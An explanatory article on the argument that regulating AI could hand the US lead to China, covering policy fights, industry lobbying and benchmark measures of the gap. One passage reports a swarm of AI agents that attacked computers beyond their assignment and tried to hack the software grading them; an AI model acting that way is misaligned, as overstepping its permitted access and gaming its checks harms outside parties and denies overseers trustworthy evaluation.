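# AI regulation and the risk of losing the lead to a rival

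## Why do people say that regulating AI could hand the lead to a rival?

AI regulation is the rules governments set for companies that build artificial intelligence and organisations that use it. Supporters worry that AI could help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons, that it could disrupt the economy, and that people might lose control of very capable systems. One of the most influential objections concerns competition between countries. The United States leads in AI, followed by China. Opponents say that if Washington imposes strict rules, American companies will slow down while Chinese companies carry on, and China will take the lead in a technology that may decide economic and military power.

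American politicians often argue that regulating AI could let China take the lead. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (Abiri, 2025). President Trump warned that November that China could "easily catch" the United States unless one federal standard replaced the separate rules of 50 states, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (2025). Chinese leaders use similar language. Abiri's law article, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

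### What the contest is about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until it performs well on vast quantities of data. This takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes compute as the most important ingredient of a frontier model, and the United States has much more of it than China.

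People usually measure the lead as the number of months since the leader first had a model as capable as the follower's best model today. In June 2026, David Sacks, an investor who served as the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

A follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's work. It can use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) lists other routes, including stolen secrets, published techniques and ideas that spread from house parties in San Francisco. Copying is easier still with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the big Chinese developers release their best models this way, according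 to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

Losing the lead would matter more if AI speeds up its own development. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces stronger AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. A lead of a few months could then widen quickly, since the country with the better model would also have better help with AI research.

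The same process frightens people who worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Amodei points to a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that attacked computers unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the software that was grading them. The swarm hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

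### Four claims, all of them necessary

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds three unstated premises in it: that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that rules put a heavy drag on innovation, and that racing without rules makes a country safer. It is easier to test when split a little further:

1. Rules slow the leader.
2. The slowdown is large compared with the lead.
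3. The rival does not slow down.
4. A rival's lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

Suppose the lead is eight months. A law that only makes companies publish documents they already have may not slow them. A law that delays the leader by one month would shrink the lead to seven, but the leader would still be ahead. So regulation could hand the lead to a rival only if it slows the leader by an amount that matters compared with the lead.

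If a rule delays the leader by ten months, a rival that slows by a similar amount still does not pass, and the rival may slow without choosing to. In a hypothetical case from ChinaTalk, distillation and similar methods give China about six months of progress, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change.

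Even if regulation does let a rival pull ahead, that outcome still has to be weighed against the harm the rules would have prevented. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thinks the comparison is easy. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes him as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. But someone who thinks careless development in any country could cause a disaster that kills millions could accept all the other claims in the argument and still want the rules.

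Sacks has a reply that weakens one of these requirements. He says that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". On that view, a rule does harm by shortening the lead, even if the rival never overtakes. This is a fair point, since a thinner lead leaves less room for later mistakes. But it also lowers the stakes, because the harm to weigh against the benefit of the rules is then a shorter American lead, which is much less bad than a Chinese lead.

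Abiri's question about how durable a lead is applies here to both the leader and its rivals. If capabilities spread between countries within months, the leader would gain little from a short period of faster, unregulated development. For the same reason, a rival that got ahead would struggle to stay there, unless recursive self-improvement let it pull away.

### Which rival?

Politicians who talk about "the race" nearly always mean the race with China. Companies also worry about each other. If Anthropic alone waits three months to test a model, OpenAI and Google may take its customers. In an open letter in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said that each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi, reprints the text.

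If a law makes every AI company in a country wait, none loses ground to another, so fear of domestic rivals is a reason to want a rule. But rules don't affect all companies equally. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, warned that compliance costs barely affect big technology firms but squeeze out start-ups. Some critics suspect that the big firms know this, and speak of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

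A rival state is a different case because American law does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, so a rule that treats all American companies alike can still favour Chinese ones. The four claims fit this rival best, but they also suit companies that want fewer rules for ordinary commercial reasons. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that industry leaders stress the race when they want to avoid regulation, then sell China their best technology when that is profitable.

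Some rivals do not need a frontier developer of their own, because they can steal a model's weights or download an open model. Moving faster does not protect the leader from theft, since it gives thieves a better model to steal. Slowing the leader gives these thieves no advantage, and a rule that makes companies guard their weights makes theft harder. Open models strengthen the case against regulation, though, because American safety checks cannot stop anyone from running a Chinese open-weight model. 80,000 Hours expects Chinese developers to match the most worrying American models after about six months, so a rule that keeps a dangerous American model off the market may provide only months of protection.

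### Which rule?

AI regulations differ widely in their effect on the speed of development. Transparency laws are the mildest for developers, who must publish safety plans and report incidents but don't need approval before releasing a model. The main American examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Alexander says such bills require the biggest companies to disclose what their models may and may not do, write a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, check whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if it could.

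Pre-release testing goes further by requiring checks for dangerous abilities or behaviour before a model is released. In the strict version, a government agency can refuse permission. Opponents compare this to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, and Sacks was attacking the prospect of an "FDA for AI" in June 2026. A company loses sales while it waits for approval, but the wait does not by itself stop it from using the model internally or working on the next one. ChinaTalk therefore treats longer testing separately from limits on development.

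Limits on speed or compute do affect development. A government might cap the computing power used in training, or restrict the use of AI to automate AI research. This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve without stopping development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour. Such limits are meant to slow the leader, and the dispute is over how much they do so and what the rival does meanwhile.

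Rules on how schools, hospitals and firms use AI could slow its adoption. Alexander's example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which he says required any institution that uses AI to make decisions to assess every year whether the system discriminates, notify the people affected, and let them appeal. Such a law costs AI developers little, but it may lead a small business or a clinic to do without AI. Alexander thinks China hopes to win on adoption, by using slightly weaker models in factories, robots and drones while better American models are used to answer questions from data centres. So a country could keep the best models and still lose its lead in using them.

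### The main positions

Sacks and Trump argue that regulating AI would make the US lose the race. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a public ranking of coding ability in July 2026, Sacks called the result "concerning", and Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how he used it to argue for a hands-off approach. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, quotes a post in which Sacks tells AI companies that want to slow down to go ahead. He opposes a system of government approval, which he fears would produce a cartel, and he doubts that China would join any deal. Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins". AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* records that he accepts there could be guardrails, but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports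 that he told Pacific leaders in November 2026 that his government opposes anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

Amodei wants AI development to slow, but only as much as the American lead over China allows. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious national security risk. He agrees that a Chinese lead would be very bad, but he thinks a useful slowdown is possible without using up the whole lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says he wants laws on testing, audits and the speed of self-improvement instead.

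Scott Alexander thinks the safety rules now under discussion would cost too little to matter. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), he estimated that they would add one or two percent to the cost of training a model, and argued that they might even help the United States, for instance by forcing companies to guard their secrets better. He accepts that the race matters, and that much heavier rules, or rules on everyday uses of AI, like Colorado's, could do real harm.

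Other writers reject the idea of a race, or at least of a race that somebody wins. Alexander himself argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that nobody "won" electricity, and that every developed country has it today. He made that comparison on the assumption that AI is an ordinary transformative technology, which believers in recursive self-improvement deny. Bauschard challenges those believers more directly in *The Race to What?* (2026). He asks which capabilities the lead is in, and how a small advantage in models would lead to domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI did become strong enough to outweigh all of those, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. He nonetheless agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, wants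 the two countries to consider working together, and says that China is closing the gap for reasons other than too much American regulation.

A last group wants a joint halt. The campaign organisation PauseAI asks for a treaty that China also signs, with enough enforcement that each side can trust the other to stop. If the treaty worked, the rival would slow down too, so the disagreement with this group is mostly about whether anyone could negotiate and enforce one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests beginning with American limits, which would also leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from, and then widening them into an international agreement.

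### Reasons for speed that need no rival

Much of the case for building AI quickly does not depend on competition with China. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A delay in finding cures causes the same number of deaths whichever country leads in AI.

People make a similar argument about the economy. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment*, Swanson expects American firms to invest more than $6 trillion in chips, power, networks and buildings over five years. He warns that a bureaucratic approach to safety could endanger that investment, along with far larger gains in productivity. Swanson is an advocate, and the long-run gains are guesses. Still, a rule that slowed useful products would do economic harm even if no foreign company gained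 from it.

Defence is more of a contest between countries, because military strength is relative. But part of defence does not depend on which country leads. Criminals and careless developers can also do damage with AI, and Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for stopping them. He still wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent that time making their systems safe.

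## How has the fear of losing the lead shaped AI law?

American companies cited competition with China to argue against regulation years before chatbots became popular. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Since 2024 the argument has come up in nearly every fight over rules for frontier models, and its proponents have won some of those fights and lost others. Opponents of a rule usually had other reasons too, so it is often hard to tell how much the fear of falling behind China mattered.

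### California's two bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and state before release that they had taken reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. From 2026 they would also have had to hire outside auditors every year.

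The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby their representatives against SB 1047, an AI safety bill, arguing that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, which Zvi reprints in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not mention China. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller models and hold back useful innovation. Zvi, who supported the bill, does not believe him, because weeks earlier Newsom had worried about the bill's effect on small developers and now he was complaining that it left them out. Zvi suspects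 that the real motive was lobbying, worry about California's industry or presidential ambition, but this is a guess. The campaign against the bill had used the race argument and got the veto it wanted, but nothing in the message shows that this argument persuaded Newsom. He did have California's own lead to protect, and he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state.

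A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder transparency law, also by Wiener, that left out the shutdown requirement and the yearly audits. New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

### Washington against the states

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right, because the old order had "hamstrung American AI companies" with no regard for whether China would do the same. Trump had promised to revoke the order long before R1 appeared, so Sacks was using the model to justify a decision Trump had already made.

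Trump ordered officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI, and companies submitted proposals. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, in which the company cited the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that a "patchwork" of state laws could undermine America's leadership. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

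In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget bill. The ban would have blocked state rules without creating federal ones. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The House passed the bill on May 22, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The senators who voted to remove it included Republicans who also feared losing to China.

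Later that month the White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state regulation, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, above all for the Department of Defense. Congress still had not overridden the states' AI laws, so Trump signed an executive order against them in December 2025, shortly after warning that China could easily catch up. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

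### An order cancelled hours before signing

The clearest case of this fear changing a rule came in May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown an extraordinary ability to attack computer systems, and Trump was about to sign an order on the cybersecurity risks of such models. The order included a voluntary programme for government agencies to test powerful new models 90 days before release. He cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". Two weeks later, on June 2, he signed a version that shortened the 90 days to 30.

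Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, calls the signed order only "slightly slimmed-down". The programme was voluntary in both versions, so a company that objected to the 90 days could have declined to take part. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also thinks Trump's reason was poor. China has had far heavier testing rules since 2023, and its developers largely caught up with American ones while those rules were in force. He does not think the rules helped them, and instead credits talent, capital and engineering, which he thinks matter much more than regulation.

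Amodei wanted the opposite change. A week after the signing, he argued that testing should be mandatory and should cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### From the employees' letter to the White House Accord

In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Trump treats competitive pressure as a reason not to slow down, while the employees saw it as a reason for governments to help everyone slow down together.

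Amodei took up their phrase on September 12, after the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, and proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
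2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so this step needs the government's help.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, China above all, while keeping their export controls.

This plan concedes much to the race argument. Its first step takes little time away from development, and its second slows companies in democracies by no more than Amodei thinks the American lead allows.

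Surprisingly, several of his rivals agreed that the pace should slow, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman made the same promise on evaluators, but he saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control the field.

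In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, Zuckerberg argues that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe, and points out that Meta delayed its Muse agent without demanding that its rivals wait too. In the same article, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, calls regulation inadequate and wants an immediate international moratorium on frontier development. Trump said that critics were describing things that "won't happen", and repeated that he wanted to keep the lead over China.

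On September 29 Trump brought Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI.) Each company is to set up controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. The controls should cover dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop models from accidentally hacking into systems.

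Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the text provides for no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, though the signatories agreed to meet and work out standards, which could later become law.

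The Accord includes a weak form of Amodei's first step but not his second, since it sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology. His concern for American dominance is consistent with an agreement that doesn't limit speed, but industry also had simpler reasons to prefer rules it could write and enforce itself.

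### Amodei's five principles and the bills in Congress

The November 2026 elections changed what was politically possible. As Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, explains, federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, who followed Trump's lead, and the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. On November 30 Amodei published an outline of what a law should contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* spells out the five parts:

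1. Companies assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. A powerful new model may not help to develop its successors for some time, perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. Companies must meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

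The fourth part, the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, affects the lead most directly. Amodei thinks that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a wait of two or three months is a third to a half of a six-month lead. But the company's staff and older models could continue research during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter. How much shorter depends on how much of the research the newest model would have done. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment (making sure that the model does what its developers intend).

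Some readers thought Amodei's plan gave the government too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Others thought the plan was too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so.

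Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts they would have much effect. He believes evaluators have so far had less access than the companies promised because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a company could satisfy a duty to report risks without taking it seriously, and says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 but uses a different one in practice. He considers Amodei too cautious on China because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei acknowledges.

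*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, the reverse of what the House voted for in 2025.

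- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest of them in one respect, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model harms third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

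Only the SAFE AI Act comes close to Amodei's limits on speed. Schiff's bill is closer to the "FDA for AI" that Sacks attacked in June. Trump opposes strict regulation, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

### Europe, with little lead to lose

The European Union has no company level with the best American or Chinese developers, so its politicians fear falling further behind rather than losing a lead. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and has separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models. American opponents of regulation have this law in mind when they warn of "European-style" rules.

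Americans openly put pressure on the EU over its AI rules. In 2023 Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if the company could not comply with the AI Act, and in February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Two months later the European Commission published a plan to make Europe a global leader in AI. That November it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 in most cases, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The EU has since agreed to postpone them.

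The proposal did not delay the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. So the EU gave more time to the European banks, employers and manufacturers that use AI, but not to the mostly American companies that build frontier models. That makes sense for a region hoping to gain from AI by using it. It also suggests that competitiveness can be a reason to postpone rules even in a place that is not competing to build the best model.

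### Who gains from each argument?

Sacks, who has told companies to slow down if they want to, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking regulatory capture. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes him as saying that demanding their preferred rules in exchange for slowing down could amount to "blackmail of the public and the political system". Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, thinks that a slowdown would protect the leading companies, and that talk of dangerous AI is useful publicity before they go public.

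Some people who want more regulation are suspicious of Anthropic too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell its shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. He concludes that someone outside the industry should set the pace.

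These critics show that Anthropic has a motive. To show capture, they would also need to find rules that favour it. The best candidate is Amodei's request for help with antitrust law, which would let the leading companies agree on how fast to compete. The rest of his proposals fit the charge less well. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's framework of June 2026, which applies only to developers above certain thresholds, at first measured in compute, so most start-ups would be exempt. Developers above the thresholds would need an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a system meant to stop them from picking the most lenient one. Amodei also opposed the ten-year ban, wants states to be able to pass stricter laws, and rejects the idea that obeying a federal law should protect a company from lawsuits. A company that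 wanted lenient rules for itself would probably ask for the opposite on all these points.

Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less compute over time, and proposes moving to thresholds based on what a model can do. That is sensible for safety, but it should worry small developers because it could bring much smaller companies under rules that the largest ones helped to write.

Sacks's remedy leaves a problem unsolved, because a company that stops alone may lose customers and companies that agree to stop together may break antitrust law. He also has a personal interest as an investor, and Transformer lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI among his holdings.

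The evidence that companies promoted the race story to avoid rules is firmer, because much of it is public. Besides Andreessen Horowitz's website, Transformer cites Facebook and television advertisements about protecting America's edge over China, which were run by the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds. The group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund in 2025 that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. In 2017, Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

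Companies paid to spread the argument and stood to gain from it. That does not prove that the argument is wrong or that the companies disbelieved it, and Transformer accepts that some of them are sincere. Transformer is not neutral either, and discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic. But anyone can check the advertisements and the submissions to the government.

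Anthropic has used the race argument too. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, and in 2025 the company asked the government to remove barriers to the rapid deployment of AI. Anthropic now mostly uses the threat from China to argue for export controls, which would hold back some of its competitors. Nvidia, which makes its money selling chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

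## How large is the American lead, and how is it measured?

Amodei would let American companies slow down by no more than their lead over China, so his plan needs a figure for that lead. The estimates published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nearly a year. Most of those based on many tests fall between four and nine months. Much of the spread arises because people measure different things and call them all "the gap".

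### Two ways to count the months

Estimates of the lead, such as Sacks's six to nine months, usually measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving now.

Suppose the leader scored 100 on some scale in January and has gained three points a month since. In July it scores 118 and the follower reaches 100, so the lead is six months. If the follower gains two points a month, it needs nine months to reach 118. If it gains six a month, because following is easier than going first, it needs only three. So a law that halted American development for six months would not necessarily eliminate a six-month lead, but a shorter halt might eliminate it.

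The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both the current lag and the catch-up time for Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 scored between two American models from February and March on a broad index, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. scaling01 then extended the trend of Chinese scores to the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Chinese models as a group would reach it in March 2027, and Moonshot, on its own steeper trend, in late December 2026. scaling01 measures these gaps from the announcement of Mythos in April, which gives 11 and 8.6 months. Measured from Kimi K3's release, the catch-up time is about eight months for the group and five for Moonshot. Both dates assume that Chinese developers would keep up their pace, which is doubtful if they had no newer American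 models to learn from.

### From test scores to months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produces the most widely used measure of the gap. Its Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and old benchmarks become too easy to tell new models apart. Epoch AI therefore uses item response theory, a method education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with capability, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Doing well on hard benchmarks raises a model's rating more than doing well on easy ones, and nobody has to set the weights by hand.

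To express the gap in months, Epoch takes the best Chinese model on a given day and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and was never under four. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

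The measured size of the American lead depends on which American model the count starts from. In Epoch AI's scores for 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, has 151.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in mid-November. Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release and five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro's, which is the figure Epoch's rule gives.

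The same choice may help explain an oddity in Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, which is nearly a comparison of China with America because most leading Chinese models are open. Since January 2026 the open models have trailed by an average of four months and eight points. But Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate it takes almost seven months, not four, to rise eight points.

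### How three points can be eight months

Other well-known figures compare raw scores, which make the American lead look nearly gone. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap at about 2.7 percentage points in 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that used the LiveBench benchmark. The Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 on it after a September release, against 83.4 for Anthropic. The gap in Bloomberg's analysis had been 15% earlier in the year.

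The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, tests Chinese models itself. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the gap varied enormously from test to test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
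| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Benchmark scores differ little when both models solve nearly every task, even if one model is much more capable. CAISI estimates capability with a simple form of item response theory, in which the chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), where θ is the model's capability and δ the task's difficulty. It reports capability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. But on questions that DeepSeek gets right 97% of the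 time, GPT-5.5 should score 99.8%, a gap of less than three percentage points.

Overall, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked level with American models only two months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, a government centre, may have a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap where an independent index shows a steady one. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw any results, which is a real safeguard, but outsiders can't check the private tests, which account for some of the largest differences.

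CAISI's later results showed a smaller gap. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open models trailed by four to seven months on hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

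### Kimi K3 and the summer of parity

The coding ranking that Kimi K3 topped in July covers only front-end work, the building of the parts of a website that users see. A company called Arena runs the ranking, which is based on which models' work people prefer. Kimi K3 scored 1,679 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder. On the chess-style scale that such rankings use, a 48-point lead means voters would prefer Kimi K3's work over Fable 5's about 57% of the time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on this result and a strong showing in Arena's text ranking. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI".

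Other tests of Kimi K3 don't support that. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it got about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on an index combining several tests, placed Kimi K3 behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculates a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, but 58% of the weight was on agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among Kimi K3's strengths. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, which included no hacking tests and little serious mathematics. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12.

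In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AISI and America's CAISI asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it was already dangerous to weakly defended networks. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi put the overall American lead at a minimum of four months and probably six.

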